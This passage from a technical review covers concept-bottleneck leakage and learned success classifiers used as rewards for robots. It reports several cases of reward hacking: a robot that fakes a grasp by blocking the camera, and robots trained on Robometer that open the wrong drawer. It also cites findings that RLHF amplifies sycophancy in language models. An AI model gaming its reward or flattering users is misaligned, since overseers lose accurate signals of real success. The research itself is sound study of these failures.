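*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment with handwritten digits that shows the effect clearly. The model must say whether a digit is odd or even, but it has active concepts for only two of the ten digits. If all digits are equally common, a model that knows only the true values of these concepts would get those two digits right and guess the rest, for an accuracy of 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%. A model can do better if it receives soft values, which are probabilities instead of a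 plain yes or no. The probability that a picture shows a 4 might be 0.10 for a 9 and 0.001 for a 0. Both values correctly mean "not a 4", but the difference helps the model tell a 9 from a 0.

Leakage can arise when a network learns its concepts and its task together, because training then pushes useful information into the concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) also found leakage in networks that had learned their concepts before any task was chosen, even with concepts that had nothing to do with the task. In the same paper, adding unlabelled variables to absorb the extra information did not prevent leakage completely, and neither did removing correlations between the concepts.

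High accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage, and the model's task performance doesn't reveal it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) therefore proposes comparing two simple classifiers, one trained to predict the answer from the true concept values and the other from the network's values. If the second does better, the network's values contain information that the true values don't. The test requires true values for every concept, which an auditor can get in Atari but often not elsewhere.

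### Remedies, and a case for allowing some leakage

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the digit experiment, but it would also discard the network's uncertainty, which is useful when a picture is unclear. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces the learned classifier with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class. The paper claims that this eliminates leakage from soft values, but two classes with the same concepts then get the same score, so the model can't tell them apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses decision trees to find and limit leakage, which it measures by how much the soft values reduce uncertainty about the answer once the yes-or-no values are known.

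Other designs add a side channel for the extra information. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes one that lets the model use the image as well as the concepts, so that less of this information has to be encoded in the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the side channel itself as a form of leakage, since it affects the answer without passing through any named concept. SCoBots have no side channel, because Delfosse and colleagues wanted every input to the decision to be understandable.

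Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is worth keeping. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model with no concept for scales will be bad at recognising reptiles unless the information gets through some other way. He proposes training the model so that it also predicts well when a person sets all the concepts to their true values. People could then correct the model reliably even if its concepts leak. He accepts that a user could not fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning, but points out that no model with an incomplete concept list can fully explain its predictions.

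This trade-off is less attractive to an auditor. Suppose the warehouse robot has no predicate for free space, and a network supplies the truth values. The network might learn to give `At(robot, shelf_3)` a value of 0.97 when the shelf has room and 0.93 when it is full, and the policy might learn to place a parcel only above 0.95. The robot would work better than one without the leak. But `At(robot, shelf_3)` would appear as true in the log in both cases, so an auditor could not tell from the log why the robot placed one parcel and not another. The missing predicate would also be harder to notice, because the robot would rarely fail for lack of it.

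The variable for the opponent's paddle contained exactly what its label described, so the Pong agent's shortcut did not involve leakage. The variable was informative about the ball only because the game makes the paddle and ball move together. The names let Delfosse and colleagues see that the agent was using the wrong paddle, but they still had to study the opponent's movements to learn why that worked. The names also did not stop the agent from learning the shortcut, since it worked as well for a SCoBot as for an agent that sees only pixels.

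Deleting the opponent was an unusually easy fix, because an agent can win at Pong without seeing its opponent. A warehouse robot might similarly learn to find parcels by following another robot that always drives towards them. Its designers could spot this flaw in the robot's rules, but they couldn't delete the other robot from its model without risking a collision. They would have to change the training instead, for example by having the other robot sometimes drive to an empty shelf.

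## Robots rewarded by learned success classifiers

The Pong agents could get the position of every object from the console's memory, and the game kept score. Robots usually lack both advantages. A warehouse robot has only camera images, and its reward depends on a judgement about whether they show parcel 1 on shelf 3. People can make this judgement at a glance, but a robot learning by trial and error may need thousands of judgements. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) say in *ROBOREWARD* that existing methods rely either on people labelling attempts or on hand-written reward rules that take a long time to tune and break easily. A goal written in predicates would give a precise reward, but it needs state variables that are often unavailable outside a simulator, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. Many researchers therefore train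 a model to judge success from images.

### From an image to a reward

One option is to keep the predicate and learn only how to find the objects. People draw boxes around parcels and shelves in a set of images, and a detector learns to predict such boxes in new images. A short rule then computes the reward:

```
detector:   image → a box for parcel_1 and a box for shelf_3
predicate:  On(parcel_1, shelf_3) is true if the lower edge of the parcel's
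            box meets the shelf's surface in the image
reward:     1 if the predicate is true, otherwise 0
```

Someone who reads this rule can spot a weakness before the robot moves. The image is two-dimensional, so a parcel held in front of the shelf can satisfy the rule as well as one resting on the shelf.

A success classifier learns from images of successes and failures, without using the boxes, and outputs a probability p that a new image shows a success. The reward can be 1 whenever p exceeds some threshold, or it can be log p, which also gives the robot some credit for getting closer. For example, if p rises from 0.01 to 0.10, log p rises from −4.6 to −2.3. A reader can't check the classifier's criterion for success in advance, as they could with the rule for the boxes.

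### Why training finds the errors

Early in training, when successes are rare, a classifier with low error rates can still pass mostly failures. Suppose 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the classifier passes 95% of successes and 1% of failures. In 100,000 attempts, it passes 95 of the 100 successes and 999 of the 99,900 failures. Only 95 of the 1,094 attempts it passes, or about 8.7%, are successes.

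These errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over all failures. Say most of them come from attempts in which the robot holds the parcel up to the camera:

| Kind of attempt | Attempts | Passed by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real delivery | 100 | 95 |
| Parcel held up to the camera | 1,000 | 950 |
| Any other failure | 98,900 | 49 |

In a simple model of training, each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to how often it passes. In the next round, 8.7% of attempts are real deliveries, 86.8% are parcels held up to the camera and 4.5% are other failures. The unchanged classifier now passes about 90% of failures instead of 1%, because nearly all failures are now of the kind it gets wrong. Real deliveries level off at about 9% of attempts, because holding a parcel up to the camera passes just as often as delivering it, and further training therefore favors neither.

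By the same reasoning, a low average error does not guarantee a good policy. Let R be the true reward, between 0 and 1, and R̂ the learned reward. Regret is the difference in R between the best possible policy and the policy that scores highest on R̂.

```
ε = average of |R̂ − R| over the attempts in the data
C = the largest factor by which any policy can make some kind of attempt
    more common than it is in the data

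regret ≤ 2 · C · ε
```

The bound has a factor of 2 because the learned reward can overrate the chosen policy by at most C·ε and underrate the best one by the same amount. In the example, real deliveries make up 0.1% of the data, so a policy that always delivers makes them 1,000 times as common, and C is at least 1,000. With an error rate of about 1%, the bound comes to 20, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. The actual regret after training is about 0.91. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the classifier could make no more than one error in 20,000 attempts. For this reason, *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates learned rewards by the true reward of the policies they produce, instead of by their prediction error on the original data.

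A reward model's accuracy on recorded data can still help predict how well a robot trained with it will perform. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with reward models of varying accuracy and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the robot's eventual performance. But their robots started from a policy trained on demonstrations, so they probably stayed closer to the recorded situations than robots that start with random movements would.

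### The apparent grasp and classifiers that keep learning

An early example of such an exploit involved a reward shaped by people's judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on goals that people expressed by choosing between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its gripper between the camera and the object. The robot only appeared to be grasping the object, and the people judging the clips approved.

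More labels would not have helped, because the judges would have seen the same misleading view. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the judges. In the warehouse, a second camera at the side of the shelf could fix the same problem.

A classifier can also make mistakes that the images themselves would let it avoid, simply because it has never seen certain kinds of failure. VICE, the method that Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed, deals with these by repeating three steps:

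1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
2. Train the classifier to tell these states from a user's examples of success.
3. Train the policy on the updated classifier's reward.

If the robot starts holding parcels up to the camera, images of this become negative examples in the next round, and the trick brings less reward once the classifier learns to recognise it.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movements. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away. On average, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. In a task where a robot arm pushed a cylinder, VICE reduced the final distance from 0.25 to 0.09. These distances don't show whether the robots exploited the fixed classifier or just got no useful guidance from it.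 Guidance clearly mattered, because VICE also did better on both tasks than a reward that was always correct but given only inside the goal area.

The same experiments show that a goal defined by an event must also specify when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues gave another simulated robot the goal of being at a target either at every time step or at least once. Its average distance from the target was nearly the same under both goals, but its closest approach was 0.97 for "at least once" and 2.01 for "every step". A classifier for `On(parcel_1, shelf_3)` doesn't specify whether the parcel should be on the shelf at every step or at least once, so the designer has to decide that separately.

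VICE treats everything the policy does as a negative example, including real successes, so the classifier's confidence in those successes falls as the robot improves. It also can't remove a trick that produces the same image as a success, because that image would then appear among both the positive and negative examples. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which uses VICE on real robots, warns that a classifier can also be too accurate. If it easily separates the robot's states from the goal states, it gives almost no reward for anything the robot does, so designers have to limit its accuracy.

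People can supply the missing labels instead. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) extends VICE with queries to a person during training, so that real successes need not count as negatives. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a system that looks for errors before the agent acts, by generating imaginary behaviour that the reward model rates highly and asking a person to label it. In a simple navigation task, this greatly reduced the share of bad states that the model classified as good. Reward models trained by other methods wrongly learned that the agent should continue up and to the right after passing the goal.

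Similar problems occur outside robotics. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) lists the apparent grasp alongside language models whose text gets a high learned reward but poor ratings from people. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model as the language model changes, giving more weight to examples that the current version is more likely to produce. This improved summaries and chatbot answers. But reweighting can only use examples already in the data, so it would not help with a trick the original model never tried.

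### General reward models and the shortage of failures

VICE needs a new classifier for each task, trained on 500 to 10,000 success examples in the experiments above. The reward models of 2026 take a video and a plain-English instruction, and the same model can judge many tasks. Their developers start from vision-language models and train them further on recordings of robots.

Most of these recordings show successes, so a model trained on them alone would see few failures. Lee and colleagues create examples of failure for their model, RoboReward, by pairing a successful video with an instruction it does not fulfil or by cutting the video off before the robot finishes. RoboReward learns to score each attempt's progress from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues chose this scale after a simulation in which robots learned almost as well from a learned progress score as from the true reward, but clearly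 worse from a learned yes-or-no judgment. On their benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes, the two versions of RoboReward ranked first and fourth among 22 models.

A video that stops early shows an unfinished delivery, but not a robot dropping the parcel, wedging it between shelves or holding it up to the camera. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds real failures to its training data. A failed attempt's progress is hard to score, so the model also learns from comparisons, which only require knowing which of two attempts is better. It trains on three tasks at once: estimating progress in each frame, detecting success, and choosing the better of two videos. Its training examples include videos of the wrong task, for which it must predict zero progress, and videos that run backwards for a while, during which its progress estimate must fall.

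Tests on successful videos alone would have missed most of the benefit. The following results come from recordings in new scenes. They cover six types of body, counting human hands, and three of the six were not in the training data:

| Training | Progress rises steadily in successful videos | Ranks failed, partial and successful attempts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
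| With comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both measures are correlations with a maximum of 1. The first hardly changes, while the second doubles.

Liang and colleagues then used the reward models to improve a real robot arm's policy. Its success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. They report that RoboReward often gave the maximum score of 5 when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Liang and colleagues developed Robometer, and each result comes from 20 trials. In terms of predicates, the robot made `Holding(x)` true for the wrong x, and a score of 5 doesn't show which object the reward model treated as the target.

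### High predicted progress without success

A robot encounters fewer strange situations if it starts from a policy that already works some of the time. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots instead began with random movements and learned 40 tasks, mostly in simulation, with a purpose-built reward model as their only source of reward. The model, also called SOLE-R1, looks at recent video frames, writes a short explanation of what has changed, and then gives a progress score between −100 and 100.

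Part of its training data comes from a structured state. In simulation, the positions of the gripper, the object and the goal are known exactly, and a formula combines them:

```
remaining distance = (1 − β) · (distance from gripper to object)
                     + β · (distance from object to goal)
```

The designers choose β for each task and convert the result into a progress score. Templates turn the same distances into written explanations, for example that the gripper has moved closer while the object has stayed still. SOLE-R1 therefore learns to estimate from images what the simulator could compute from named variables.

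Robots trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with 7 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 for Google's Gemini models. Schroeder and colleagues also plotted each model's predicted progress against the robot's true success. On failed tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini mostly predicted high progress, which is the pattern of reward hacking. SOLE-R1 usually predicted low progress on its failed tasks, so the robot had failed to learn but had not been rewarded for a false success.

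In a manual review of 100 attempts, falsely detecting success was the main error in 9% of SOLE-R1's failures, 42% of GPT-5's, 38% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 35% of Gemini Robotics-ER's. In some of these cases, the model mistook an object hidden behind the gripper for one that the robot had lifted, much as the judges did in 2017. The reviewers were SOLE-R1's own developers, and newer general models may do better. SOLE-R1's caution also made it more likely to miss brief events, such as a latch releasing, which left the robot without a reward for real progress.

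SOLE-R1 became much easier to exploit when it was trained without real failures, even though its training still included videos that ran backwards. Without the written explanations, its scores became flatter and noisier, and robots learned less, but they did not mainly turn to hacking. The explanations seem to help the model detect small changes. The experiments did not test whether they would also help a person find the model's mistakes.

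Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, traced one such exploit to premature success detections. They used an unmodified vision-language model as the success detector for a simulated robot that had to fit a nut onto a peg. The model often classified the attempt as successful while the robot was still picking up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot did not complete the task in any of five runs.

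Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the instruction and leaves the model alone. It cuts a handful of demonstrations into clips of increasing length, most of which show an unfinished task. A second model then rewrites the instruction to correct the detector's mistakes, and the system keeps a new version if it scores higher on:

```
score = (share of unfinished clips rejected)
        + 0.01 · (share of finished clips accepted)
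```

The small weight reflects how damaging false successes are, but it can also make a useless instruction score higher than a useful one. An instruction that makes the detector reject everything scores 1.00, while one that makes it accept every finished clip and wrongly pass 2% of the unfinished ones scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search several times from different starting points and keep the best result, which can score up to 1.01.

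Robots learned better with the rewritten instructions, both in simulation and on a real arm that put a lid on a pot. The instructions are also text, so a person can read and edit what the detector should count as success. But all the clips come from successful demonstrations, as with RoboReward's shortened videos, so the search has no examples of the ways a robot might later learn to fool the detector.

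### When the wording changes the verdict

If the instruction affects the detector this much, rewording it without changing its meaning might affect the detector too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions. In one example, a model scored the same video for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl", giving it 1 for one phrasing and 5 for the other.

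The table shows how often a model judged the same video a failure (1 or 2) under one paraphrase and a success (4 or 5) under another:

| Model | Synonyms | Different sentence structure | Action restated as a goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

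Each video had about nine paraphrases, and one contradiction among them was enough to count. A single paraphrase reversed the original verdict less often. For GPT-5.1 in the last column, for example, it did so 10.1% of the time. Some paraphrases might have changed the meaning slightly, but three language models had screened them. In a sample of 210, the models caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that people considered different in meaning.

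Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were not reliably more consistent. Training on robot videos with progress scores seems to help more, since RoboReward did best despite its small size. RoboReward had some advantage, though, because the test recordings come from the same collections as its training data. Jeung and colleagues also had the models choose the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, the more consistent ones chose better attempts.

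A robot in training usually has one fixed instruction, so it won't necessarily receive contradictory rewards. But its designer may choose a wording without knowing which mistakes the classifier makes with it. Scoring a sample of videos under several paraphrases would reveal some of these mistakes before training starts. A predicate removes the dependence on wording, because both radish sentences translate into `In(radish, pink_bowl)`, which a person can check once. The robot would still need a detector to tell whether the radish is in the bowl or only in front of it.

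## The wrong-drawer experiment: how success and error rise together

In the nut-and-peg task that Gumbsch and colleagues studied, measuring true success would have revealed the reward hacking. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a problem that this measurement misses. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a learned reward model's output as the reward. The robot got better at opening the middle drawer, but it also opened the wrong drawer much more often.

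Luo and colleagues call the second outcome a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on a different object and so fails the requested task. Robots make this mistake even without a reward model. *InstructMove* (2026), a test of how well robots follow instructions, examined 18 failures of a general-purpose robot policy called π0.5. It reports that in 15 of them the robot lifted an object that resembled the target in some obvious way, such as its colour or shape. A reward model that accepts such mistakes can therefore reinforce them from the start.

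### Training on a verdict and on the true state

The upper drawer of the simulated cabinet starts partly open, and the instruction is "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt is a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer ends more than 20 mm further open than it began. All other failed attempts are "other failures", and in most of these the robot makes little progress. The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

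Luo and colleagues then trained this policy with Robometer, the model trained on progress scores and comparisons between videos. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt along with the instruction, and the reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. As a control, they trained the same policy in the same way on the simulator's measure of completion, which is the distance the middle drawer is open divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. They classified 512 test attempts per policy using the simulator's exact drawer positions, which the reward models never received.

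The table gives the average changes from the starting policy, in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Only the reward differed between the first and last rows, so it must account for most of the extra wrong-drawer openings. The gap between the two rows was 9.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. Three more runs with each reward brought the estimate to 8.3 points.

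Liang and colleagues had already found that RoboReward rewards robots for picking up the wrong object, and the new results show the same weakness in their Robometer. The recipe in the third row, also from Liang and colleagues, adds a reward for predicted progress and treats the task as finished once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

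The success figures are also inflated, because an attempt counts as a success if the middle drawer is open, even if the robot has opened the upper one too. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, and about half of the increase came from attempts that opened both drawers. With the completion reward, about a quarter of the increase came from such attempts.

Luo and colleagues also ran the policies, without further training, on a real robot arm with a cabinet built to match the simulated one, using 120 trials per condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on completion in 10.0%. The 14.2-point difference between the last two has a wide interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer runs opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the completion runs. Success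 rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion reward. The interval for the Robometer increase includes zero, so that increase could be due to chance. The real-robot trials therefore provide clear evidence that errors rose with Robometer, but weaker evidence that success rose too.

### Why the accuracy check passed

A developer would normally check a reward model before training by testing how well its scores separate successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks respectable, but it fell to 0.539 when the only failures counted were wrong-object failures.

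The overall figure is an average of the figures for the two kinds of failure, weighted by how many there are of each. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures:

```
0.850  ≈  (72/424) · 0.539  +  (352/424) · 0.914
```

Most of the failures were attempts in which little had happened, and Robometer easily recognised these. The overall AUROC would therefore have been about 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had scored higher than every success.

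To find out what determined Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded attempts with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", nearly all the scores were close to zero, so Robometer detected that opening a drawer was the wrong task. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored an average of 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer scored 0.60. The scores depended on whether the robot had opened a drawer, but hardly on which drawer the instruction named. In predicate form, Robometer's criterion was closer to "there is a drawer d such that `Open(d)`" than to `Open(middle_drawer)`.

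RoboReward-8B made the same mistake when the instruction changed. A written predicate would have shown that the drawer name was missing, but Luo and colleagues had to find the fault by changing the instruction and comparing scores.

This result limits what can be concluded from Robometer's earlier tests. Liang and colleagues showed that Robometer scores a video higher when it matches its instruction, and credited this partly to training on videos of the wrong task. Such videos may teach a model to tell opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, that a model judging success can reject only the kinds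 of failed ending that its negative examples cover, unless it grounds the object named in the instruction.

### How training reweights the outcomes

The second check, whether true success rises during training, passed for a different reason. It can be derived from a standard model of training in which the policy gains reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let τ be one complete attempt, r(τ) its reward, π₀ the starting policy's distribution over attempts and π the new one. Training then maximises:

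```
E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)
```

E_π[r] is the average reward under the new policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to measure the distance between distributions, and β sets the size of the penalty. A large β keeps the new policy close to the old one, so 1/β measures how strongly training optimizes for reward.

To find the maximum, define a distribution π\* that multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by e^(r/β):

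```
π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β) / Z,     where Z = average of e^(r/β) under π₀
```

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives r(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. If we put this into the quantity being maximised, it becomes:

```
β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)
```

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best policy. Adding up the attempts with a given outcome c gives the new share of that outcome:

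```
p(c) = p₀(c) · M_c / M
```

Here p₀(c) is the outcome's starting share, M_c is the average of e^(r/β) over starting attempts with that outcome, and M is the average over all starting attempts. When training pushes only gently, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to:

```
p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all attempts) / β]
```

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. Wrong-object failures can meet this condition even though they score below successes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that learn from human ratings. Such training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often if agreeing earns a higher average reward than correcting the user.

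The drawer figures can be used to illustrate the formula. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so the mean for other failures must have been about 0.18. Suppose that 1/β is 1 and that every attempt scores exactly the mean for its outcome:

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean score | e^score | Share × e^score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
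| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.822 | 58.4% |

Dividing each product by their total, 1.408, gives the new shares. They show how the shares of successes and wrong-object failures can both rise as the share of attempts that achieve nothing falls. They are not predictions for the actual experiment, because the value of 1/β is arbitrary and real scores vary within each outcome.

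With these scores, wrong-object failures would keep increasing until the overall mean reaches 0.61, when only about 7 failures of other kinds remain for every 100 successes. A developer might see steady progress until then and end up with a robot that often opens the wrong drawer.

Paired attempts before and after training show the same pattern. In five Robometer runs from a different starting policy, 302 failures that had not involved the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures.

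Luo and colleagues also applied the formula to the individual scores of all 512 starting attempts, choosing β to match the increase in reward that training had achieved. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing attempts occur, while real training can also produce new behaviour. It was less accurate for a classifier trained on simulator labels, predicting a 33.3-point increase in success when the measured increase was 15.9 points. It seems to predict the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

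Pushing harder for reward can produce a more familiar kind of reward hacking. As 1/β grows, the highest-scoring attempts matter more than the averages. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues kept the robot's movement generator fixed and trained policies only to choose which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise the generator starts from. One of these policies opened the wrong drawer in 54 of 64 attempts, up from 8, and its successes fell from 12 to 4. Here, the developer would have noticed a problem from the falling success rate.

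### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues tested their explanation on a second task, since it had been fitted to one result and might not hold elsewhere. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore another cube, the decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. Training could therefore increase decoy stacks mainly by reducing target stacks, so the relevant comparison was between the scores of these two outcomes.

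When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores for stacking whichever cube came from the second of the two positions. With the decoy in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. With the cubes swapped, stacking the decoy scored 0.52 and stacking the target scored 0.73. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase when the decoy was in the second position, but not when the target was there.

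The third arrangement had the target in the first position, with a near-red decoy in some attempts and a blue one in others. Robometer gave much lower scores for stacking the blue decoy. Because the policy chose roughly the same position whichever colour the decoy was, Luo and colleagues expected the low scores for blue to make the policy avoid the decoy's position altogether. They again predicted no increase.

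All three predictions were correct. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement. In each of the other two, they fell from 18% to 0%, and success reached 88% and 84%. Training on the simulator's true success signal also removed wrong-object stacks in the first arrangement, so the task did not force the robot to make this error.

The same reasoning gives developers a check they can run before training:

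1. Run the starting policy on a set of test situations.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other kind of attempt, so the check compared the average for wrong-object failures with the overall average. It used between 120 and 512 attempts, while one training run used 5,040. On a real robot, a person can label the videos by hand. Robometer's average on the starting policy's videos from the real cabinet was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have rejected Robometer.

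The check was right in all nine main experiments, and seven of the predictions came before training. But choosing what to compare takes some understanding of the policy. If Luo and colleagues had used the drawer rule in the second stacking arrangement, they would have compared the decoy's 0.52 with an overall mean of 0.34 and wrongly predicted an increase. Someone also has to think of the failure in advance. Without a category for parcels wedged between shelves, the check will count them as other failures and may miss a high score for wedging.

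These experiments cover two simulated tasks and one physical cabinet, with one to eight runs per reward. The policies were trained for a single task and started with low success rates, which left many low-scoring failures that training could turn into higher-scoring outcomes. The upper drawer also started partly open, which may have made it easy to choose by mistake. In the experiments with 24 noise patterns, 11 of 20 runs produced more wrong-object failures, so the effect is common in this set-up but not inevitable. The experiments don't show how often it occurs with general-purpose robot policies.

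### Putting the other drawers back

Training more gently does not remove the problem, because wrong-object failures had already increased at the earliest checkpoint Luo and colleagues tested. They also tried subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the correct instruction. This made the problem worse because Robometer gave high scores for opening the middle drawer under both instructions.

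A classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels did work. From the second starting policy, it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. But this approach needs labelled examples for each task.

Their main repair keeps Robometer and changes the pictures it receives:

```
for each of the 8 frames of a finished attempt:
    load the simulator state saved at that moment
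    put every object the instruction does not name back where it started
    render a new picture
score the 8 new pictures with the original instruction
```

If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new pictures show that drawer back in its starting position and the middle one still closed, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing. If it has opened the middle drawer, the pictures still show it open. Robometer's average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

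Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as the changes from training on the simulator's measure of completion. Wrong-object stacks fell to zero in the stacking arrangement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks when Luo and colleagues rendered new pictures without moving anything back, so the improvement came from the reset.

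A simpler rule would give no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved. Luo and colleagues tried this with a limit of 1 mm, and success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts. The starting policy had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them. A looser limit might have worked better, but a designer would have to choose one for each task. The re-rendered pictures leave out these nudges, so a successful attempt keeps its reward.

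For the same reason, the repair doesn't protect against side effects. If the warehouse robot knocks parcel 2 to the floor while delivering parcel 1, the new pictures show parcel 2 back in its place. In the drawer experiment, the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 points, counting both successful and failed attempts. The repair would also need changes for tasks in which the robot must move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box that blocks the shelf.

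The repair requires the simulator to store each drawer as a separate object whose position can be changed, and someone has to specify which objects the instruction names. Camera images and a vector of 512 unlabelled numbers don't list objects separately. With an explicit object state, a designer could often write the goal directly, as the completion reward did, so the repair is mainly useful when the objects are known but nobody has written a success test for every task. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's state only to compute the reward, and the trained policies worked from their usual observations, so the robot itself does not need a structured world model.

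A robot that learns in the real world has no saved state to reset. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin et al., 2026) aims to reduce the same kind of error using only video and text. A vision-language model first lists the objects in the scene. It then describes what the robot did without seeing the instruction, so that the instruction can't bias the description. Finally, it writes down what success would look like and scores the description against that. In one real-robot test, a competing reward model gave high rewards for both the right object, an ice cream cone, and the wrong one, a banana. Robots trained with D&A succeeded more often than those trained with the other reward models.

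A person can compare the written description with the video. But the description can still name the wrong drawer, which would make the score wrong even if the success criterion were correct. Luo and colleagues did not test a reward model of this kind, so it is unclear whether one would pass their check on the cabinet.

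## Reward machines with unreliable event detectors

Robometer gave each drawer attempt a single score that didn't show which drawer it was based on. A reward machine instead explicitly divides the task into stages, with rules for which named events move the task from one stage to another and how much reward each transition gives. People can write one by hand and check it line by line, but it still relies on detectors to report the events.

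### A machine for mining gold

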